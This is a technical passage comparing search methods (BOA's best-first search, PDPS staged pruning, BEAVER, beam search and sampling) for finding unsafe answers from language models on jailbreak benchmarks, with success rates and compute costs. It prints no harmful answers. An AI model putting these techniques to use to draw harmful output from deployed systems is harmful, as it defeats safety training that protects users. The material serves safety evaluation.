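Trial continuations take a lot of compute. Running eight continuations of 448 tokens for each of 1,024 first blocks generates about 3.7 million tokens, eight times what it would take to finish every answer once. Eight trials can also easily miss the unsafe endings. They include none 17% of the time if g is 20%, and 85% of the time if g is 2%. An unsafe trial continuation is already the failure the search was looking for, so it makes little sense to use trials only to decide which partial answers to keep. It makes more sense to use them once, to train a score that takes less compute. According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, the training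 data for the monitoring model Qwen3Guard-Stream was labelled this way, and a language model checked the labels.

Shorter trials use less compute. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tried them on mathematics problems, extending each partial solution by one or three steps before scoring it. This generally did worse than the other methods they tested when the extra steps were counted in the compute budget.

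### Noisy scores in a wide search

A larger starting pool contains more unsafe answers, but also more harmless ones with misleadingly high scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model this with n candidates for the next step of a solution, only one of them correct. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the correct candidate's quality is higher by Δ. With many wrong candidates, at least one is likely to have a large error in its favour. The expected advantage of the luckiest is roughly

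bias ≈ σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

When the bias exceeds Δ, the best-scoring wrong candidate will on average beat the correct one. Solving for n gives what Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

| Δ / σ | Maximum useful pool |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 91 |
| 4 | 2,982 |

Because of the exponential, a small improvement in the score has the same effect as a large increase in width. A pool of 1,024 would need a Δ of about 3.7σ.

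But the limit is too strict for staged search. It concerns whether the correct candidate scores highest, while a search that keeps 256 of 1,024 candidates only needs the correct one to be in the top quarter. Purely random errors also don't make selection worse than picking at random, even when there are more candidates than the limit, though they do make it less accurate. With 16 candidates and Δ equal to σ, the formula puts the limit at 2.6 candidates, but the correct one still scores highest about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

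Errors that favour a particular kind of harmless text can do far more damage. For example, OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. Suppose that 5% of first blocks are harmless but always outscore the unsafe ones, and that the search keeps 64 blocks. A pool of 1,024 has about 51 of these harmless blocks, which leaves 13 places for the next best, probably including the two unsafe ones. A pool of 4,096 has about 205, which fill all 64 places, so the search discards all eight unsafe answers in the pool. Increasing the number of blocks it keeps along with the pool size would avoid this.

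Dalal and colleagues' experiments also point to errors of this kind. They ran beam search over reasoning steps on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with widths from one to four. One score was perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, and the other came from a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual steps. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a width of one to a width of four.

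| Model | Perplexity | Trained step scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The losses are uncertain, since the standard error for Llama at width four was 3.4 points, but perplexity clearly didn't help. Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 questions that Mistral got right at width one and wrong at width four. The wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity, which led the search to choose fluent mistakes. PDPS uses essentially the inverse of perplexity as its quality measure, so the small weight it gives to quality is probably an advantage.

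Dalal and colleagues found that the two best candidates were nearly tied in 44% of selections by perplexity on the biology questions they examined. They recommend checking for near-ties in a small trial run, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A near-tie for first place matters less in a search that keeps many candidates, where the important gap is between the worst candidate kept and the best one dropped.

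Snell and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2024. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a trained step scorer to guide beam search. They compared this with best-of-n in another common sense, where the scorer picks one of n finished solutions. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but often fell behind as the budget grew to 256 solutions. Some of the solutions it selected ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

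On easy problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On fairly hard ones it consistently beat the baseline, and on the hardest no method helped much. A prompt with a small ρ resembles a hard problem, because the model seldom produces the target answer on its own, so these results are mildly encouraging for staged search. They also suggest that pruning by a harm score could be counterproductive on prompts that already often draw unsafe answers.

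The number of cuts matters too. Qu, Qin and colleagues, in *Calibrate Once, Choose the Beam*, use a language model to score its own partial plans for getting through a maze. They measure the precision p of its choices on 24 labelled mazes and predict the success of a beam of width k over L steps as

success ≈ [1 − (1 − p)^k]^L

With p = 0.5 and k = 4, this gives 52% for ten steps but 88% for two. PDPS cuts its pool only two or three times, so a poor score has few chances to do harm.

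Testers can measure how a score affects pruning before they rely on it. Given 1,024 stored answers to each of several prompts, they can truncate every answer to its first 64 tokens, apply the selection rule, and count how many of the unsafe answers the rule keeps. This gives the retention rate for the first round of pruning without generating new answers. The estimate is rough when there are few unsafe answers. If the rule keeps 14 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

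## Best-first search guided by a harm score

Best-first search keeps its unexplored partial answers in a queue, sorted by a score. At each step, the program takes out the highest-scoring partial answer, extends it, scores the extensions and adds them to the queue. If a promising branch turns out badly, the program can return to one it passed over hundreds of steps earlier. PDPS, the staged search by Hajra and colleagues, never returns to a partial answer it has cut, so one bad cut can lose the only unsafe answer in the pool.

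*Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) shows that best-first search and beam search are the same program with different settings. Beam search sorts its queue of partial answers by length, shortest first, and limits how many of each length it extends. Best-first search has no such limit and sorts by score alone.

BOA sorts its queue by an estimate of harm rather than by log probability. Log probability can only fall as an answer grows, so a search that sorts by it keeps returning to short partial answers. In the toy example, such a search would extend B (−1.60) before A Y (−1.66). It would reach the unsafe opening D (−3.95) only after extending every unfinished refusal with a probability above 1.9%.

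### The question BOA answers

In their paper on BOA, originally titled *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) ask whether any unsafe answer has a probability at or above a given threshold for a particular model, prompt and set of decoding settings.

A fixed threshold wouldn't work, because the probability of any exact wording shrinks with every token. One suited to 20-token answers would rule out nearly every answer of 200 tokens. Lin and colleagues therefore compare each answer with ordinary answers of the same length:

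τ(n) = ε · Lₙ

Here n is the length in tokens, and Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled answer. The tester chooses ε, the likelihood budget. In the experiments, Lₙ is computed from answers to harmless JailbreakBench requests, so the threshold for unsafe answers is based on the likelihood of ordinary helpful ones.

In the toy vocabulary at temperature 1, L₁ is 0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019², or about 0.47. With ε = 1, only A reaches the threshold. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the threshold is 0.000047, and D is well above it.

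ε limits how unlikely an answer's tokens can be in total. With ε = 10⁻⁴, an otherwise typical answer can have one opening token that is 10,000 times less likely than usual, or 200 tokens that are each about 4.5% less likely than usual. Allowing a very unlikely opening token suits models whose safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

The threshold applies to one exact wording, so Lin and colleagues are wrong to describe ε = 10⁻⁴ as covering failures that may appear once in 10,000 answers. If L₁₀₀ were 10⁻²⁰, a 100-token answer could pass with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, and nobody would ever see that wording twice. How often users see some unsafe answer depends on ρ, which adds up the probabilities of all the unsafe wordings. The answer to BOA's question can be no even when ρ is 2%, if thousands of unsafe wordings share that 2% and each falls below the threshold.

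In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) instead build a small tree, with at most two tokens per step and a depth of eight, and add up the probabilities of all the openings that a judge considers harmful. Four models that refused every JailbreakBench request under greedy decoding had totals ranging from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B. Eight tokens can hardly contain much harm, so these totals probably measure how readily a model starts to comply.

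Using an average for Lₙ also makes the threshold sensitive to a few very predictable answers. Suppose one harmless request in 100 gets an answer with probability 10⁻⁵, and the other 99 get answers with probability 10⁻¹². The average is about 10⁻⁷, so those 99 ordinary answers would fail the test at ε = 10⁻⁴. A geometric mean would be less sensitive to outliers.

### The two phases

BOA first samples ten answers with the model's default settings and stops if the harm judge flags one, so it spends little time on prompts that often produce harmful answers. The original version also collected words typical of refusals and avoided them while sampling. The later version, which produced the results below, has only the sampling phase and the priority search.

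The priority search repeats these steps:

1. **Choose.** Take the partial answer with the highest score out of the queue.
2. **Extend.** Add each next token that the decoder allows and that keeps the probability above the threshold.
3. **Try.** Sample ten trial continuations of each extension, up to 200 tokens long.
4. **Check.** If the judge flags one of them as unsafe, return it and stop.
5. **Score.** Otherwise, average the judge's graded scores for the trial continuations, and put the extension in the queue with that average.

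The search ends without a result when the queue is empty or after 600 seconds.

The trial continuations are a rough substitute for g, the probability that a partial answer ends unsafe, and any of them may itself be an unsafe answer. In the earlier copying example, a promising block ended unsafe 20% of the time, so ten continuations of such a block include at least one unsafe answer 89% of the time. BOA can therefore find more unsafe answers than a shrinking pool that continues each survivor once.

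For the first 20 tokens of an answer, BOA gives every eligible token the same chance. After that, it follows the model's own probabilities, which keeps the text coherent. If all four openings in the toy vocabulary are eligible, ten continuations drawn with equal chances would include D 94% of the time, compared with 18% under the model's probabilities at temperature 1. With equal chances, the average score no longer estimates g, because the model would rarely take many of these paths. This doesn't matter in a search for a single answer, because that answer still has to clear the threshold.

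Averaging could be a weakness when unsafe endings are rare. Suppose all ten continuations of one partial answer are evasive and score 3, while another partial answer leads to nine flat refusals that score 1 and one near miss that scores 6. The averages are 3.0 and 1.5, so BOA extends the partial answer with evasive continuations first, although the near miss may be closer to a failure. The other partial answer stays in the queue, but the search may run out of time before returning to it.

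Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid trial continuations by reading the model's internal numbers. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model and calculate the average difference between the two groups inside the tested model. This gives a harm direction, and the score of a partial answer is

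score = (b / length + similarity to the harm direction, summed over layers) × probability

The number b helps the search explore short partial answers that don't yet look harmful. Scoring this way takes one run of the model per partial answer, which is far less computation than generating ten continuations. But the probability factor shrinks as partial answers get longer, which pulls the search back to short ones. BOA can follow one branch a long way down because its average doesn't shrink with length.

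### BOA against sampling and beam search

Lin and colleagues tested eight models on 128 prompts from JailbreakBench and HarmBench, with default decoding settings and ε = 10⁻⁴. Sampling and beam search each ran until they found an unsafe answer or had processed as many tokens as BOA. The table gives the attack success rates, and its last column gives the difference between BOA and sampling in number of prompts.

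| Model | Sampling | Beam search | BOA | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 4 |

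BOA did best on all eight models. If it were no better than sampling, it would come out ahead on all eight about once in 256 times, so the advantage is probably real, but it is small on most models. Two models account for 25 of the 47 extra prompts, and the lead on each of the other six is three to five prompts, which a second run could change noticeably. The 80% improvement that Lin and colleagues report for Llama 2 is an increase from five prompts to nine.

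The gain may vary so much for several reasons. On Vicuna, sampling left only 11 prompts for BOA to add. Gemma's default temperature is 1.0, so ordinary sampling already picks unlikely tokens fairly often. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B run at 0.6, where giving every eligible opening token an equal chance makes a bigger difference.

Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B also runs at 0.6 and gained only three prompts. It had fewer eligible tokens per step than the 8B model (about 1.8 compared with 2.3), so there were fewer unusual openings to find. It also runs more slowly, which leaves less time to search for them.

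The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the queue. Some of the gain may come from giving opening tokens equal chances, which could also be used with plain sampling. A baseline that samples its first 20 tokens this way, without a queue, would show how much the queue adds.

### Judging time

The comparison gives both methods the same number of tokens but not the same time. BOA's ten-minute limit includes judging time, while sampling had no time limit. BOA probably needs more judging per token, because it must judge each continuation of a long partial answer, even one that adds only a few tokens. It also needs graded scores to sort its queue, whereas sampling needs only a yes-or-no judgment. BOA's lead could be smaller if both methods had equal time.

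Judging was the main bottleneck. Lin and colleagues added four improvements one after another and counted how many texts the priority search judged per prompt.

| Version | Texts judged per prompt | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| No improvements | 992 | – |
| Refusal filter added | 2,810 | 2.8 times |
| Faster top-p added | 3,015 | 1.1 times |
| Batched judging added | 7,504 | 2.5 times |
| Cache added | 9,726 | 1.3 times |

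The filter looks for common refusal phrases near the start of a text and then uses a small language model to check whether the text is a refusal. Only texts that pass both checks go to the slower main judge. The others get a very low score but stay in the search, because a model may refuse first and comply later. For the same reason, the filter ignores an opening refusal when later text shows signs of compliance.

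The faster top-p uses only the 512 most likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. BOA also judges texts in batches. It caches the verdicts and can reuse one when its current path is the beginning of a text it has already judged.

Together, the improvements raised the number of judged texts almost tenfold. Filtering and batching would also speed up plain sampling, so most of this gain isn't specific to best-first search. The cache helps tree search in particular, because many texts in a tree share the same beginning.

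### A lower threshold and a longer search

Lowering ε lets the search consider less likely answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the same ten-minute limit, Lin and colleagues found the following.

| ε | Attack success rate | Prompts (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 16 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 24.2% | 31 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 31.3% | 40 |

At ε = 1, BOA found about as many failures as plain sampling (15 prompts). Most of its advantage therefore comes from answers that are less likely than ordinary ones. Testers should keep ε fixed when comparing two models, since a model can look twice as vulnerable just because ε is smaller. A lower ε also makes the tree larger, so a search with the same time limit covers a smaller share of it.

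Even at ε = 10⁻⁴, the search timed out on 41% of prompts for Llama 3.1 70B and on 70% for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Found an unsafe answer | Timed out | Searched every path above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 89 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 53 | 58 |

The larger model timed out less often because its trees were smaller. Its refusals averaged about 12 tokens, with 1.77 eligible tokens per step, which gives roughly 950 paths. The 8B model's refusals averaged about 23 tokens, with 2.33 eligible tokens per step, which gives around 280 million paths. The 8B model generates text faster, but not nearly fast enough to make up for the larger number of paths.

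If every search that timed out would eventually have found an unsafe answer, the success rate would be 94% for the 8B model and 55% for the 70B model. If none would have, the rates would stay at 24% and 13%. These ranges overlap, so the results don't establish which model has unsafe answers above the threshold for more prompts.

### What a found answer proves

When BOA finds an unsafe answer, it returns the text. Anyone with the model's weights can read it, multiply its token probabilities and confirm that it clears the threshold. A timeout is inconclusive, because an unsafe answer may still be in the queue or further down a branch that the search has barely explored. Lin and colleagues therefore describe BOA as a falsification tool, meaning it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

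The proof still depends on the text really being unsafe. A judge that reads 9,726 harmless texts per prompt and wrongly flags one in 100,000 will produce a false success on about 9% of prompts. The search makes such errors more likely because it concentrates on the text the judge scores highest. Lin and colleagues chose the judge that led to the most discoveries in a separate development test, which can also favor a judge that raises more false alarms. BOA stops at the first answer the judge flags, so there is only one text per prompt to check, and someone could read all 31 for Llama 3.1 8B.

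A search that runs out of paths is stronger evidence of safety than a timeout, but it isn't proof. BOA applies the threshold at every token of a trial continuation, although the definition applies it only to the finished answer. Suppose L₁ is 0.47, L₂ is 0.23 and ε is 0.05, so the thresholds are about 0.023 and 0.012. D X has a probability of 0.018 and would pass after two tokens, but the search would never reach it because D has a probability of 0.019 and fails after one. The search would also miss harm that starts after the 200-token limit.

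Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could use BOA to prove that a set of prompts has no unsafe answers with a probability above one in a million. This looks ambitious, because on Llama 3.1 8B the search ran out of paths for only 8 of 128 prompts, and even those cases have the gaps just described.

An interrupted search can still put bounds on ρ if it keeps track of probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also keeps unexplored branches in a queue, but sorts them by probability and records how much probability remains unexplored. At any moment, ρ is at least the total probability of the unsafe answers found so far, and at most that total plus the unexplored remainder. In the toy example, once the program has confirmed that A is a complete refusal, ρ can be at most 36.3%, even if nothing is known about B, C and D.

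A tester could calculate the same limits for BOA's queue, but they would usually be wide because BOA is designed to avoid the refusals that hold most of the probability. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that their search order needs the fewest model runs to settle every path above a given probability. However, that order reaches rare failures last.

The experiments used answers of only 16 to 32 tokens, yet the lower and upper limits were still far apart. For toxic text from Qwen3 4B, they averaged 9.2% and 31.6%. These limits are enough to identify a prompt that often fails. For a prompt with ρ = 0.002, however, the program would have to confirm that nearly 99.8% of the probability is safe before the upper limit came close to the true value.

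## Success and cost at an equal budget

Lin and colleagues gave BOA and plain sampling the same number of tokens. Hajra and colleagues instead compared PDPS with other methods at the same number of finished answers, which leaves out the computation PDPS uses on the partial answers it discards.

The PDPS experiment used the same four models and four test sets as the comparison of diverse beam search with sampling, which gives sixteen pairs of model and test set with 100 prompts each. A HarmBench classifier built on Mistral 7B labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. With 16 finished answers per prompt, the average attack success rate was 83% for PDPS, 45% for best-of-n sampling and 43% for diverse beam search. With 64, the averages were 96%, 70% and 61%.

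| Model | PDPS, 16 answers | Sampling, 16 | PDPS, 64 answers | Sampling, 64 | Sampling, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.8% | 21.0% | 90.5% | 42.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.0% | 48.3% | 98.5% | 77.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5% | 67.3% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.3% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 73.5% | 98.8% |
| Average | 82.9% | 45.3% | 96.3% | 70.1% | 96.5% |

PDPS improved most on sampling where sampling had a low success rate. With 16 answers, its lead was largest on Llama 2 7B with JailbreakBench (90% against 21%) and smallest on Qwen2.5 7B with MaliciousInstruct (89% against 82%). With 64 answers, its lead was largest on Llama 2 7B with AdvBench (81% against 18%) and smallest on Qwen2.5 7B with MaliciousInstruct (100% against 95%). Compared with diverse beam search at 64 answers, the results ranged from a PDPS lead of 97% against 22% on Llama 2 13B with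 AdvBench to a tie at 99% on Qwen2.5 7B with HarmBench.

Hajra and colleagues give these gains as percentages, but they are percentage points. The average lead of 38 points over 16 sampled answers is a relative increase of 83%, and the lead of 26 points over 64 sampled answers is an increase of 37%. Some of the printed gains are also wrong. The largest lead over sampling is 79 points in the text but 69 in the results. Four of the printed gains for Llama 2 13B differ by two to ten points from those calculated from the success rates beside them, although the average gain is the same either way.

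### The ceiling of 1,024 complete answers

With 64 answers, PDPS reached at least 97% of the ceiling set by 1,024 complete answers on all sixteen pairs. With 16 answers, it reached 80% of the ceiling on eleven of the pairs.

PDPS with 64 answers went above the ceiling on three pairs, by eight, five and two prompts out of 100. The largest excess was on Llama 2 7B with AdvBench. A Beta curve fitted to the sampling results for that pair suggests that two separate runs of 1,024 answers would typically differ by about four prompts. A difference twice that size is unremarkable as the largest excess among sixteen comparisons, so chance alone could explain it.

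Matching the ceiling is weaker evidence for the selection rule than it looks. On three of the four models, 1,024 complete answers include at least one unsafe answer for nearly every prompt, and often many. If a prompt has ρ = 0.02, about 20 of the 1,024 answers are unsafe, so a search that discards nine tenths of them still keeps two on average.

Qwen3 32B is a better test of the pruning rule because it is harder to break. On AdvBench, 1,024 complete answers succeeded on only 56% of prompts. PDPS with 64 answers succeeded on 43%, or 77% of that ceiling, so pruning clearly lost some unsafe answers. Its success rate was still nearly three times the 15% for 64 sampled answers.

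### Counting the tokens

With answers of up to 512 tokens, the schedule for 16 answers generates up to

1,024 × 64 + 256 × 64 + 64 × 128 + 16 × 256 = 94,208 tokens

and the schedule for 64 answers up to

1,024 × 64 + 256 × 64 + 64 × 384 = 106,496 tokens.

The first total is enough tokens for 184 complete answers, and the second is enough for 208. In the main comparison, sampling generated only 16 and 64 answers, respectively, so PDPS used 11.5 times as many tokens as sampling in the first case and 3.25 times as many in the second.

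The two schedules use almost the same number of tokens because they generate most of them in the first two stages, which they share. Cutting the pool from 64 to 16 after 256 tokens saves 12% of the tokens and lowers the average success rate from 96% to 83%. The schedule for 64 answers is the better choice unless finished answers are expensive to judge.

The budget matters when comparing these methods. On Qwen2.5 7B, sampling 64 answers succeeded on 86.8% of prompts, slightly more than the 85.5% for PDPS with 16 answers, and used about a third as many tokens.

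### An estimate for sampling with the same tokens

Hajra and colleagues tested sampling with 64 and 1,024 answers but not with 184 or 208, so the estimates below come from the Beta formula for best-of-n sampling, fitted to pass through both measured points. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters apply only to one set of prompts and one combination of attack, model and judge, so each model has its own curve, averaged over the four test sets.

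| Model | PDPS, 16 answers | Sampling, 184 (estimate) | PDPS, 64 answers | Sampling, 208 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 65% | 91% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82% | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Average | 83% | 86% | 96% | 88% |

By this estimate, PDPS with 64 answers still beats sampling, but its average lead shrinks from 26 points to about 9. Most of that remaining lead comes from Llama 2 7B. PDPS with 16 answers would lose to sampling on three of the four models.

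The curves could be off by several points. Extended down to 16 answers, they give an average of 38%, whereas the measured average was 45%. A Beta curve can also fail altogether. Zhang and colleagues tried one on an attack that succeeded on nearly every draw for some prompts and only rarely for others, and it could not reproduce even the success rate they had measured at 100 draws. They drew no conclusions about larger numbers of draws. Estimating a value between two measured points is safer than extending a curve beyond them, and the choice of curve changes the result little. A power law, the pattern whose origin Schaeffer and colleagues explained, gives an average of 89% at 208 answers when fitted to the same two points.

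Sampling with 208 answers would succeed on between 78% and 95% of prompts, apart from random error in the measured rates. These limits don't depend on the choice of curve. Each further answer cuts the share of unbroken prompts by a smaller factor, because the most vulnerable prompts break first. That share fell from 54.7% at 16 answers to 29.9% at 64. If it kept falling by the same factor per answer, it would be 4.9% at 208, so the true share can't be lower than that. If it fell by a constant factor per answer between 64 and 1,024 answers, it would be 21.7% at 208. The true share can't be higher than that, because it falls faster at first.

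PDPS with 64 answers reaches 96.3%, just above this range, so its lead at equal tokens is probably real. The range for 184 sampled answers is 77% to 93%. PDPS with 16 answers falls within that range, so only the fitted curves suggest that it would lose.

### Longer answers and running time

PDPS spends the same amount on its early stages whatever the maximum length of an answer, so its relative cost falls as that maximum grows. Call the maximum L, and keep the first two blocks of the schedule for 64 answers at 64 tokens each. The total is then

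1,024 × 64 + 256 × 64 + 64 × (L − 128) = 73,728 + 64L

Completing all 1,024 answers takes 1,024L tokens. Dividing the first total by the second gives the relative cost:

0.0625 + 72 / L

The 0.0625 is the compute used to complete 64 answers out of 1,024, and 72 / L is the extra compute used on partial answers that the search discards.

| Maximum length | Relative cost | Complete answers for the same tokens |
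|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.3% | 208 |
| 1,024 | 13.3% | 136 |
| 2,048 | 9.8% | 100 |
| 4,096 | 8.0% | 82 |

Hajra and colleagues also measured running times. On Qwen3 14B with a maximum of 4,096 tokens, PDPS took about 8% as long as sampling 1,024 complete answers, which matches the formula. With a maximum of 512 tokens, it took 29% as long, well above the formula's 20%. They attribute the extra time at short lengths to the 1,024 partial answers that PDPS starts with, but the formula already includes those. At 512 tokens, sampling 64 complete answers also took noticeably longer than the expected 6% of the time for 1,024, which they attribute to small batches that left the graphics processor partly idle. The small later stages of PDPS may have had the same problem.

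A tester who pays for processor time would therefore compare PDPS at 512 tokens with about 300 sampled answers on this model. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 94% for the sampled answers, compared with 98% for PDPS.

On Llama 2 13B, the running time was between 10% and 17% at every length, with no clear trend. The average was 13%, the same as the average of the four figures in the table. The shortest answers took less time than the formula predicts, and the longest took more. This may be partly because a model does more work per token as the preceding text gets longer, which the formula doesn't account for. Hajra and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to uneven processor use across the stages and think a better implementation would be faster.

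Diverse beam search took slightly longer than PDPS on Qwen3 14B and about as long on Llama 2 13B, until it ran out of memory above 2,048 tokens. PDPS is less likely to run out of memory. Its partial answers affect each other only when the program prunes them, so a tester can extend a large pool in smaller batches.

### How many unsafe answers the cuts must keep

The relative cost leads to a simple test of whether pruning is worthwhile. Suppose a staged search starts N partial answers, continues each survivor once, and has retention rate r and relative cost c. On a prompt with a very small ρ, its chance of success is about

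N × ρ × r

The same tokens would pay for c × N complete answers, and their chance of including an unsafe one is about

c × N × ρ

N and ρ appear in both expressions, so staged search does better when

r > c

To pass the test at 512 tokens, PDPS has to keep more than 20.3% of the partial answers that would end unsafe if it finishes 64 answers, and more than 18.0% if it finishes 16. At 4,096 tokens, keeping 8.0% is enough when it finishes 64 answers. Random pruning always fails. It keeps 6.25% of the unsafe answers when 64 of 1,024 survive, and the required share is always higher than that because the search also spends compute on the partial answers it discards.

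For example, on a prompt with ρ = 0.0002, drawing 208 complete answers finds a failure 4.1% of the time. PDPS with 64 answers does equally well at a retention rate of 20.3%. It succeeds 9.7% of the time at a rate of 50%, and would succeed 18.5% of the time even if it lost nothing. Perfect pruning can gain at most a factor of 1 / c, which is about 4.9 at 512 tokens and 12.5 at 4,096. Only a search that copies promising partial answers can exceed that limit.

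The results for Qwen3 32B allow a rough estimate of r. Sampling had a success rate of 15% with 64 answers and 56% with 1,024. A Beta curve through these two points reaches 43%, the result for PDPS, at about 430 answers, so PDPS did as well as a search that kept about 42% of the unsafe answers. Because the 43% was measured on only 100 prompts, random error means r could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, but that whole range is above 20.3%. The same curve gives a success rate of about 31% for 208 sampled answers, which use as many tokens as PDPS. On this model, PDPS therefore probably finds failures on about a dozen more prompts in 100 than sampling does at an equal budget.

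The rule is for prompts that rarely fail. On a prompt with ρ = 0.05, both methods succeed almost every time and r hardly matters. The retention rate can also vary between prompts. A selection rule that keeps 80% of the unsafe answers on half the prompts and none on the other half averages 40% and passes the test, but more computation of the same kind would never help with the second half.

### Short refusals

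All these figures are based on every answer running to the maximum length of 512 tokens. Refusals are usually much shorter, averaging about 23 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B. Sampling can stop as soon as a refusal ends, so completing the whole pool takes far fewer tokens.

The next table shows the effect when each answer is either a 23-token refusal or runs to 512 tokens. It assumes that the program stops generating when an answer ends, and that PDPS finishes up to 64 answers and keeps unfinished answers in preference to finished ones.

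| Answers that run to 512 tokens | Tokens to complete all 1,024 | Tokens for PDPS | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 524,288 | 106,496 | 20% |
| 50% | 273,920 | 85,504 | 31% |
| 25% | 148,736 | 75,008 | 50% |
| 10% | 73,626 | 58,880 | 80% |
| 2% | 33,567 | 33,567 | 100% |

In the last row, only about 20 of the 1,024 answers continue past the first block. PDPS keeps 64 answers after pruning, so it completes all of the long ones and saves no tokens. When 10% of the answers are long, PDPS has to keep more than 80% of the unsafe answers to beat sampling. Pruning saves tokens only by discarding long answers, and a model that nearly always refuses briefly produces few of them.

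This is a problem for staged search because the models that fail most rarely often refuse most consistently. Staged search saves more on models that write long refusals or often write long, harmless answers.

Whether the search stops extending finished answers depends on the program. The algorithm printed in Hajra and colleagues' paper adds a block to every answer that survives pruning and has no rule for answers that have already ended, so anyone who reuses their code should check how it handles them. Continuing past the end token wastes computation and may give the judge text that no user would see.

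The running times suggest that finished refusals freed little computing in the tests. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the time for PDPS on Qwen3 14B matched a formula that treats every answer as running to the limit, although few answers from a chat model are that long. In the simplest form of batch processing, a finished answer keeps its place until the longest answer in the batch is done. A batch of refusals with one long answer then takes about as long as a batch of long answers. Other software immediately gives the free place to a new answer, which would make sampling use much less computing and bring the relative computing use of PDPS closer to the lower rows of the table.

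A fair comparison therefore counts the tokens used for each answer. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) does this for attacks that alter the prompt. It measures the computation for each answer separately, allows for text that the model doesn't need to process again, and compares methods at the same total number of arithmetic operations. Adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation. Without repeated sampling, one of those attacks used less than 0.01% of its computation to generate its single final answer and the rest to improve the prompt.

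### Stopping at the first unsafe answer

Sampling has another advantage, which a comparison at a fixed budget leaves out. It produces complete answers from the start, so a tester who needs only one failure can stop at the first. PDPS must make all its cuts before it has a complete answer to judge. On a prompt with ρ = 0.1, sampling takes ten answers on average to find a failure, or at most 5,120 tokens, while PDPS with 64 answers takes up to 106,496.

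Combining the two is cheaper than running PDPS on everything. In the main comparison, 64 sampled answers were enough for 70% of prompts. A tester could draw those first and run PDPS only on the remaining 30%. The average cost per prompt would be at most

64 × 512 + 0.30 × 106,496 ≈ 64,700 tokens

This is 39% less than running PDPS on every prompt. The expected success rate can't be lower than with PDPS alone, because every prompt without a failure in the first 64 answers still gets the full search. Stopping the sampling at the first failure would save more. BOA's sampling phase serves the same purpose.

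### The cost of judging

A token budget covers only the tested model. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose counting the arithmetic operations of every model involved. One pass through a model takes about

2 × N × L operations

where N is here the number of parameters and L the number of tokens it reads or writes. In their tests of three attacks, the average answer had 180 to 320 tokens, but the judge read 1,800 to 2,200 tokens each time. With a judge about the same size as the tested model, judging an answer takes roughly six to twelve times as many operations as generating it.

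The published totals seem to leave out most of the judge's computation. A judge with eight billion parameters needs about 32 trillion operations to read 2,000 tokens, but the reported total for breaking half the HarmBench prompts on Qwen2.5 7B with a set of prompt templates is only 22.8 trillion operations per prompt.

Counting the judge's computation favours PDPS because PDPS sends only its finished answers to the judge. If the judge is as large as the tested model and reads 2,000 tokens per answer, each sampled answer uses 2,512 tokens, including those the judge reads.

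| Search | Tokens generated | Tokens judged | Sampled answers for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDPS, 16 answers | 94,208 | 32,000 | 50 |
| PDPS, 64 answers | 106,496 | 128,000 | 93 |

The fitted curves give an average success rate of 77% for 93 sampled answers, so PDPS with 64 answers would lead by about 19 points instead of 9. PDPS with 16 answers now also beats sampling, with a success rate of 83% against less than 70% for 50 sampled answers, since 64 sampled answers reached only 70%.

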